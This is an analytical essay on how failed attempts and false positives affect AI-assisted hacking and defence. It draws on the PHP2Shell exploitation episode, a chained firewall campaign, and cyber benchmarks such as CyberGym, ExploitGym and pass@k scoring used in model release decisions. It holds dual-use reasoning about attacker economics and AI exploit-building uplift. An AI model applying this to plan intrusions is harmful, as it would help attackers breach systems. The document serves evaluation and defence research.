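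Attackers also use AI to do the checking. In early 2026, Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research team, discovered a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group that attacks a wide range of web servers. Talos found that the group uses AI to validate and troubleshoot its attacks as well as to write exploits. This suggests that failures are a big enough problem for the group to be worth automating the fixes, but also that attackers can automate much of that work.

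### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in it that nobody could exploit, and the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the security company Calif built working exploits in 2026 with help from AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the small team of maintainers had long known about the problem. A harmless bug can become a vulnerability when somebody finds a way to use it, so a defender who dismisses it makes a serious mistake.

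Calif reported two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before releasing them publicly on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes rumours that exploits had leaked early, and a report from Amazon that its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract and record attackers, had logged an attempt on 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first mass activity to shortly after the release.

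Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials hadn't seen any succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, had expected attackers to move much faster.

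Most attackers targeting the PHP bug had an exploit that didn't work. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, spoke to dozens of experts, who said most public proofs of concept worked only in ideal lab conditions. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional." They failed partly because servers place programs at random locations in memory, so an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. VulnCheck found a way around this protection, but McIntyre said doing so was far from trivial.

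For an attacker, a proof of concept that fails on real servers is a kind of false positive, because the attacker spends time on an exploit that appears to work on millions of machines but works on none. Adrian Sanabria, who followed the episode on Substack, thought none of the public exploits worked as of 26 October.

A large number of attempts doesn't make up for this. People who say that attackers need to succeed only once often assume that attempts fail independently, so that enough of them will eventually produce a success. But copies of one faulty exploit fail for the same reason. If *q* is the chance that an exploit works on normal servers at all, and *p* is the chance that a working one succeeds on any given server, then for *n* servers

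P(at least one success) = *q* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The result never exceeds *q*, however many servers the attacker tries. With *q* at 10% and *p* at 1%, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the same as a path through three layers in the Cloud Security Alliance's example:

| Servers tried | If attempts were independent | If they share one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
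| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

To do better, the attacker has to raise *q*, which means building a better exploit and testing it.

Decoy servers make failure slightly worse for attackers. They are deliberate false positives that look like targets but contain nothing. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attacks on its decoys from nine addresses, beginning about 16 hours before the fix. One address sent 269 requests to machines that could not be exploited. The attackers gained nothing and showed defenders what to look for. The tool behind some of the attempts put its own name in the requests, which made them easy to recognise.

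Defenders also had false alarms. The security company Sophos retracted a report of successful exploitation. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel noted that some companies used "exploitation" for skilled, targeted attacks while others used it for mass attempts with tools that didn't work. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't prove that it did, because nobody knew in advance how long a working exploit would take, and early fixes at the big hosting companies may have prevented some attacks.

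Those fixes can't be the whole explanation. On 22 October, the company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about a million on a fixed release. Some of the 41 million may have had the fix under an old version number, but attackers clearly had plenty of targets. The targets were also easy to find, because somebody had already built a scanner to identify vulnerable servers from outside. The attackers lacked a reliable exploit.

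The number of targets does matter once an exploit works. In May 2026, more than 2,000 attacker-controlled addresses were automatically attacking exposed servers through an easier flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, and criminals were using the flaw to install ransomware and steal data. Help Net Security's *Stealthy hackers exploit cPanel flaw in active backdoor campaign (CVE-2026-41940)* describes these attacks.

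### What came out later

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October, when Sanabria knew of successful exploits on decoy servers but of no breaches. By then, one skilled group had already broken into real systems. On 26 October, Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) described what appeared to be a Chinese campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, only days after the fix. The lack of known breaches in the first week was therefore weak evidence that none had occurred.

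The group took far more care than the people launching faulty exploits en masse across the internet. It developed its own exploit in a lab, adapted it to particular versions of the firewall software, and combined it with a flaw in the Linux kernel, because the PHP flaws alone didn't give full control. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the group found about 19,000 firewalls through a search engine for internet-connected devices. It narrowed these to about 5,000, then to the 240 that were in four countries and ran versions its exploit could handle. It broke into 25 of them by Dream's count, or 24 according to Greig.

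If the group tried all 240, about nine attempts in ten failed, even with a custom exploit and a carefully chosen list. It could tolerate this because it had 240 chances and the failures don't seem to have exposed it in time. Dream uncovered the campaign through the attackers' own files, which included target lists and logs. On most of the firewalls, the group only left itself a way back in. It concentrated on a few servers linked to the US government, where its unreliable exploit crashed one of the two firewalls it attacked. That firewall never came back online, so the group lost a target it particularly wanted.

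Firewalls of the same model and version run nearly identical software, so the results of testing an exploit on one apply to the others. Websites vary much more. This is probably part of the reason the attackers got into firewalls, while *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported no compromised WordPress site as of 30 October.

Dream sells an AI security product and had reason to publicise its discovery, but its main claim has separate support. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers. Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and set up Chinese AI models, but the files don't show how much the AI contributed.

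Defenders still had work to do after the October release. In November, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopens the same route into PHP (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Anyone who already understood the first exploit had a head start on this one.

### Which attackers need accurate findings

Criminals who attack many targets through published flaws hardly need to discover new ones. eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed* describes a group that stole data from companies' configuration servers through a flaw published in 2021, then planted backdoors in thousands of WordPress sites. An AI scanner's precision and recall mattered little to the group because other people had already found and checked the flaws. It needed working exploits and a list of unpatched machines. It could also survive serious carelessness, such as leaving one of its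 own servers open to the public for 22 days.

AI helps such groups in other ways. The DFIR Report (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that exploited sites en masse and collected credentials for payment, banking, database and source code services. In its assessment of the years to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected that AI would mostly increase the volume and impact of existing techniques. It also expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt publicly available models.

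A state group that must get into one well-defended network needs high precision, because any failed attempt might alert the target. It also needs good recall, because a well-kept system may have only one or two usable flaws, and missing them leaves the group with no flaw to exploit. The group can reduce both needs by using another way in, such as a stolen password, or by accepting a different target. The attackers in the firewall campaign combined broad and targeted attacks, first breaking in wherever their exploit worked and then concentrating on the government servers among their victims.

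Attackers need the most time when they want a reliable exploit for an unknown flaw. Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argues that AI helps defenders more than people who build such exploits to sell (PentesterLab, 2026). He points out that these teams work in secrecy and can't send their targets to an AI company, so they depend on weaker models they run themselves. They also need a complete chain of flaws, one for each layer of protection, whereas a defender can stop the attack by fixing any one of them.

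In the earlier example with five exploitable flaws, the attacker had a usable one in 41% of cases. If an attack needs a usable flaw in each of three layers with the same numbers, the chance is 0.41³, or about 7%:

| Defender fixes | Attacker finds | One flaw is enough | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 23% | 1% |
| 80% | 30% | 27% | 2% |

The last row represents an attacker with a weaker model, which is a much bigger handicap for someone who must chain several flaws than for someone who needs only one. This assumes that the layers are independent and that defenders scan all of them equally well, which they may not. The handicap may also be small, since Valsorda expects open models to catch up with the best commercial ones within one to three months, and the firewall attackers were evidently willing to use commercial tools.

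Nyffenegger adds that defenders can repair any code that looks fragile without proving that a flaw is exploitable. The PHP bugs that the maintainers left alone in 2024 support his point. But the extra repairs are a lot of work for a small team, as curl's maintainers learned from the harmless bugs that OSS Scanner sent them.

For attackers who chain several flaws together, low precision mainly wastes expert time. If the software is public, they can test privately and fail as often as they like. A finished exploit may also work against thousands of targets, which spreads the time lost to failures across all of them. Recall matters more than precision, since missing one flaw in the chain makes the others useless.

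The claimed asymmetry is therefore real for criminals with many interchangeable targets, though it comes more from slow patching than from any tolerance for a scanner's mistakes. It also holds for a capable group that will accept one success in ten across a few hundred organisations. It is weak for groups that have to enter one closely watched network or must find a new chain of flaws before they can use any of them. Valsorda's comparison fits these attackers best, and they are also the most likely to attack targets that criminals can't reach.

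## What AI cyber evaluations count and what they leave out

AI companies and governments try to measure how much a model would help attackers before they decide who may use it. They rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Some attackers lose nothing when an attempt fails, but others lose their only target. Most benchmarks don't penalize failures, and few count the hours that defenders spend on wrong findings.

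### Detection tests

In a detection test, a model has to say which pieces of code are vulnerable. Researchers usually report precision and recall, often combined into one number called F1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. It also depends on how much of the test code is vulnerable, which the researchers choose.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on functions from a collection of known vulnerabilities. Every function was vulnerable, so no model could raise a false alarm, and precision was 100% "by construction", as the researchers point out. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of at least 0.978 on the C code, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 1.

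The lack of sound code also makes one of the study's main results hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of the vulnerable functions when it saw each function alone, but 54% when it also saw the functions each one calls. Lira and colleagues count this as a loss of accuracy, but the extra code might also have made the model less likely to flag sound functions, an improvement the test can't measure. The researchers also read a sample of the models' explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified and explained the flaw correctly in 93.6% of the cases they checked, which is better evidence of its skill than its F1 score.

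The tests in *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) included code without vulnerabilities. MultiVer uses four AI agents to check Python code for security, correctness, performance and style, and flags a sample if the security or correctness agent reports a concern. Its recall was 82.7% and its precision 48.8%. Rajan considers this a good trade-off for security work, because a missed vulnerability can lead to a break-in while "a false positive costs only review time."

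The test consisted of 100 vulnerable samples and 102 samples that developers had fixed. MultiVer wrongly flagged 85% of the fixed ones, slightly more than the share of vulnerable ones it caught. The study's other settings give a similar picture:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents vote, weighted by importance | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| One concerned agent is enough (main result) | 82.7% | 85.0% |
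| Same, without looking up similar examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Flagging everything, for comparison | 100% | 100% |

The system increases recall by labelling more samples vulnerable, but it hardly distinguishes vulnerable code from fixed code at any setting. Flagging all 202 samples would have given higher recall, higher precision (49.5%) and a higher F1 (66.2%) than its main result, which had an F1 of 61.4%.

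Whether the review time is acceptable depends on how much of it the tool uses. In the earlier example, with 10 vulnerable functions among 10,000, these rates would produce about 8,500 flags, eight of them correct. At $36 a check, each real vulnerability would cost about $37,000 to find. A real program would probably produce fewer flags, because fixed code that closely resembles the vulnerable version is unusually hard to clear. Rajan advises against running MultiVer automatically on every code change and recommends it for audits of high-value code. Even in an audit, a tool that flags 85% of the sound code saves a reviewer little reading.

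### Two tests that paid for defence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, penalised inaccurate systems in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams ran fully automatic systems for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring rules in *SoK*. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to six for a working patch, and up to one for judging correctly whether a static analysis warning was real. It could also link related submissions into one report, which earned up to seven points if every link was right but could lose up to seven if any was wrong.

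The organisers then scaled down each team's points on a program according to its accuracy there. A team with 90% accurate submissions lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. If *r* is the accurate share, all three figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

This penalty decided second place. Before it, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori's accuracy was 61.8% for triggering inputs and 31.7% for patches, and it lost 16.3 points, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Theori's inaccurate submissions dropped it to third, which paid $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

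Teams had planned for the rule. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written from interviews with the finalists before the results were announced, reports that Theori allowed itself up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by an input that triggered the bug. Team Atlanta, which won, had turned off speculative patching to protect its accuracy.

The penalty seems reasonable when checks are quick. In the earlier example with a $36 check and a $576 fix, a fixed flaw costs 6% more at 50% precision than at 100%, which matches the contest's deduction. If each check takes four hours, it costs 33% more, and the penalty looks too mild. The rules also did not count duplicates as inaccurate, though duplicates lost value with time. One team's system sent in more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw, which a maintainer would have had to sort through.

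Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the teams' scores to systems that crashed or stalled, so the ranking is a poor guide to skill.

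*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores finding and patching flaws in dollars. It uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems for which researchers had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the first task, an AI agent had to find a flaw without hints and write an exploit that worked on the current version but failed on a fixed one. In the second, it received the bounty report and had to write the exploit. In the third, it had to stop a known exploit without breaking the program. The agent had up to three attempts at each task and was credited with the bounty whenever it found or patched a flaw.

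| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90% ($14,152) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60% ($11,285) |

The test did not penalize agents for wrong findings. Codex found five of the 40 flaws. If all three of its attempts at each of the other 35 had ended in a wrong report, somebody would have had to check 105 reports. At $36 each, that would have cost $3,780, slightly more than the bounties Codex earned. The test could also be too strict, because it counted an exploit for a real flaw as a failure if the flaw wasn't on the researchers' list and the exploit didn't visibly damage the running system.

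### Tests that count only successes

Most tests of AI hacking skill don't deduct points for mistakes, though wrong attempts use up time or computing budget. In capture-the-flag tasks, the agent has to break into a practice system and return a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws, and an agent gets a point for each application on which it achieves any of eight results, such as reading protected files.

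*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tests whether agents can produce an input that triggers a known flaw, given the program's code and a description of the flaw. The input has to crash the old version of the program but not the fixed one. An agent can submit an input, read the program's response and try again. In 2025 the best agents succeeded on about 20% of the 1,507 flaws. By June 2026 Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning the best models score about as high as the test allows.

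Some failed attempts in CyberGym produced inputs that also crashed the fixed version of the software or the latest one. Wang, Shi and colleagues traced these crashes to 17 incomplete fixes and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. A defender would have wanted all 27 reports, but none of them raised the score.

Newer benchmarks start from a known flaw and test whether a model can turn it into an attack. They check success with random challenges or hidden secrets, much as XBOW's validators do. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It awards up to 16 steps per bug, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker likes. An agent has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. It can submit attempts for grading as often as it wants, and a wrong one uses up only a turn. Once the agent passes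 a step, that step counts even if later attempts fail to repeat it.

Real attackers may care a great deal about whether an exploit works repeatedly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's researchers, notes that an attacker may have only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers want it to be stable. For one V8 bug, Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit that works almost every time, while the publicly known ones work only some of the time. A less reliable exploit could have earned credit for the same 16 steps.

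*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, each with an input that triggers it. An agent has two hours to obtain a secret it can reach only by running unauthorized code, and it can reset the target at any time. An AI judge then checks that the agent used the intended flaw. The main results come from targets without some standard protections.

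Mythos Preview led on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym in May 2026. On ExploitBench, it exploited 18 of the 41 bugs far enough to run its own code. No publicly available model did so in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did on one bug when using OpenAI's own agent software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. In June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did modestly better than its predecessor on such tests. Models released since have probably passed these scores.

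The ExploitGym results show how much it matters whether one counts failures. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report the average cost of a task that an agent solved, and also the average over all 898 tasks. The second figure makes it possible to spread the whole bill over the successes:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task | Whole bill per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $23 | $259 |
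| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12 | $423 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8 | $1,303 |

Opus 4.6 has the cheapest exploits in the table if only the tasks it solved are counted, but the most expensive if its failures are included. An attacker who can't tell beforehand which flaws a model will manage to exploit pays something closer to the last column, which includes failures. Epoch AI relays an estimate that only 60% to 70% of the tasks can be solved at all, so the figures in that column are too high for an attacker who can recognise the hopeless cases.

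ExploitGym's scoring also understates, in one respect, how much a model could help attackers. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but the judge rejected 69 of those results, mostly because the model had used a different flaw from the intended one, which wouldn't matter to a criminal.

### Counting the best of several tries

Many evaluations let a model try each task several times. A score called pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent,

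pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@20 of 64%.

Laboratories use different values of *k*, which makes their results hard to compare. Epoch AI's appendix lists the choices. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, averages single attempts at its capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI reports pass@12 on its hardest capture-the-flag tasks and pass@16 on simulated networks. Anthropic uses pass@8 in its test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would score 5%, 46%, 56% and 34% under these four methods.

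An average pass@1 isn't enough to calculate pass@k, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but its pass@20 is only 44%, and its pass@k can't exceed 50% however many attempts it makes. The faulty PHP exploits hit a similar limit.

Pass@k describes an attacker well if nobody else sees the failures and success is obvious. Smart contracts are a good example because anyone can copy a public contract and rehearse a theft in a simulation, as Anthropic's benchmark does. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could have stolen $35 million this way from 12 contracts that thieves had attacked in 2026. Attackers of widely used software can often rehearse too.

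Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, overstates the chance of success for an attacker who has to try on the real target, where defenders may notice failures. With a 5% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, the chance of success falls from 64% to 45% if the defenders notice one failure in 20 and shut the attacker out, and to 21% if they notice one in five. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) therefore uses pass@1 where an attacker gets only one chance and pass@k where the attacker can start over.

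Pass@k also reflects an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker can recognise the successful attempt. In a benchmark, the grader does this. Twenty attempts with a 5% success rate produce one working exploit and 19 failures on average. If a fifth of the failures look like successes, the attacker has about five promising exploits, of which one works. An exploit that returns a secret is easy to recognise as successful, but a suspected flaw in somebody else's online service is much harder to confirm. A skilled attacker can weed out more of the failures than a beginner can, so a high pass@k probably overstates how much the tool helps beginners.

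Pass@k would also err in the opposite direction, by understating how dangerous a model is in the hands of attackers who improve their instructions between attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* found that these attackers can do better than those who repeat the same request.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

People disagreed about how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models partly because the scores measured different abilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons rated the two models about equal because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

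Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. It found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 well-known organisations. Their number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of these flaws too with the same spending.

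Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came largely from reporting fewer false positives and ranking flaws better. One likely reason is that a model good at writing exploits can test its own findings. Mythos Preview still rated the severity of flaws in curl too high. If Epoch AI is right, the exploit benchmarks do not measure the part of the improvement that helps defenders most, except insofar as exploiting a flaw and confirming it take the same skill.

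AISLE, which sells a competing system, argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of what Anthropic had advertised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight of them the function containing Mythos Preview's best-known find, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised it, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

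Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by picking out the right function. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The security company Semgrep gave several larger models the whole files and asked them to find vulnerabilities without hints, and none identified either flaw. Fort had acknowledged that the prompts sometimes included hints and that the results were an upper limit on what the models would do in a real search.

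The most informative reply came from someone who gave one of the small models the fixed version of the FreeBSD function. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and added the results to the article:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old version | Recognised that the new version was safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
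| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The six models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version of the code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the safe version. In most of the false alarms, the models assumed that a length could be negative, although the program stores it as a type of number that can't be. Three of the models reported a flaw in both versions every time.

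Fort takes the result as support for the original argument, since a good system has to catch such errors before they reach a maintainer. That is reasonable, and AISLE has made real discoveries. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that the company found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had scanned the code. But the first test showed only that small models can recognise an easy flaw when someone points them to it. Whether they are cheaper overall depends on how much it costs to discard their false alarms, which the test didn't measure.

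### One tool, two scores

Suppose a scan costs $400, including an automatic attempt to exploit every candidate. It produces the same 200 candidates as before, of which 20 are real flaws and five are exploitable. Maintainers need half an hour to check each candidate, and they accept a fix for every real flaw. An evaluator interested in attacks might count verified exploits per dollar, while one interested in defence might count accepted fixes per hour of triage. The table compares this tool with three modified versions that cost the same to run. The last column gives the net value to the defender, counting $1,000 for each real flaw, as in an earlier example, and subtracting $36 per check and the price of the scan.

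| Version | Candidates | Real | Exploitable | Exploits per $1,000 | Fixes per triage hour | Net value to defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.2 | $12,400 |
| Noisier | 400 | 24 | 6 | 15 | 0.12 | $9,200 |
| Quieter | 40 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 1 | $18,160 |
| Very cautious | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | $1,528 |

The noisier version's exploit score is 20% higher than the original's, and the quieter version's is the same. For a defender who checks every finding by hand, the noisier version is worth 25% less than the original and the quieter one almost 50% more. The exploit score therefore overstates the value of a noisier tool to this defender and understates the value of a more precise one.

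The exploit score also tends to overstate attackers' uplift, or how much more they can do with the tool than without it. The benchmarks usually start from a known flaw, leave out some protections, allow retries without penalty and confirm when an exploit works. The score fits fairly well for attackers who break into companies through published flaws, since they also start from a known flaw. It fits least well for a group that has to discover its own flaws and use them on one closely watched network. The score can also understate uplift, because benchmarks impose time limits and sometimes reject exploits that would work in practice.

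Accepted fixes per hour of triage is misleading about attackers in the opposite way. The noisier version scores 40% worse than the original, yet an attacker with an automatic checker would prefer it. The metric is a better measure of defence, but the very cautious version scores highest while leaving 18 of the 20 real flaws unreported. It also overstates the security benefit when maintainers accept fixes for harmless bugs, as curl's team often did. And it ignores the time spent writing fixes, which often exceeds triage time when most findings are correct.

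Neither score measures uplift directly, because that requires knowing what people achieve without the tool, which benchmarks seldom measure. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. That figure roughly indicates how much work a successful AI attempt replaces, but a fair estimate would subtract the time people spend on the AI's wrong attempts.

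Standard scores misstate how much a tool helps attackers and defenders, though not always in the attackers' favour. They mostly measure what a model can do when mistakes have no consequences. Mistakes have almost none for attackers who can rehearse in private or defenders who can confirm findings automatically, but they have substantial consequences for volunteers who have to read every report.

### How scores enter release decisions

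Companies use these scores to argue that a model is safe to release, or to explain why they have restricted it. Wang, Shi and colleagues list Claude, Kimi and GLM among the models whose developers have published CyberGym results. Zhang, Ji and colleagues note that the American and British AI safety institutes used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, when they jointly tested a Claude model before its release in 2024. In their safety reports, Google and Meta reported scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an attack from beginning to end. Mythos 5 scored 36.7%.

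The best-documented case is Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues say the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons. No public exploit benchmark was hard enough in April, so Anthropic relied on having the model look for unknown flaws and then exploit them. Results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out a month later and supported the decision.

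When a company wants to know the worst a model could do, it makes sense to ignore failed attempts, because the company should assume a patient attacker who can retry in private. The number of attempts still has to be clear. On one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. That is a 30% success rate per attempt, but a complete success if only the best of the ten is reported. The 30% figure is more relevant to a defender watching one network, and the best-of-ten result is more relevant to a regulator worried about persistent attackers.

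The same scores are less useful for deciding whether a wide release would help defenders enough to justify the risk. That depends on how many correct findings defenders would get per hour of checking, and on whether they could fix the vulnerabilities in time. Anthropic has collected some of this evidence through Project Glasswing, but only after deciding who would get the model.

### Measures that would count mistakes

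Lee and Brumley have published the full records of the public models' runs on ExploitBench, so anyone could count the failed submissions before each success. Laboratories could publish the total cost of a test divided by the number of successes, as in the ExploitGym calculation, and report pass@1 next to any pass@k. For detection, more studies could test each model on both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the same code, as Liu and Gao did.

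*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) extends testing to the defender's whole job. Agents have to find, prove and patch flaws, across 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. Separate scores for these steps can be misleading. In BountyBench, Codex patched 90% of the flaws it was given but found only 12.5% without help. If success at finding and patching were independent, it would have found and patched about 11%.

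Fort prefers to measure whether maintainers accept a company's findings and fixes. Acceptance is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, and it also reflects whether a real bug matters. But it depends on how busy and strict the maintainers are, and a company can improve its record by sending only the findings it is most sure of. Evaluations would also have to report the number of rejected reports and the time maintainers spent on them.

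For attackers, one could estimate the work per successful attack, including work on failed attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for a criminal gang of ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies. In its example, half the attacks fail after one day, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed, so the average attack takes 4.25 days. If all the ten-day attacks succeed, the gang spends 17 days of work per success, including seven on failed attacks.

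These numbers are rough assumptions, but they show a kind of uplift that a count of solved tasks would miss. If an AI tool halved the time the gang loses on failed attacks and changed nothing else, each success would take 13.5 days instead of 17. The gang could then carry out about 26% more successful attacks in a year, even though its success rate per attack would still be one in four.
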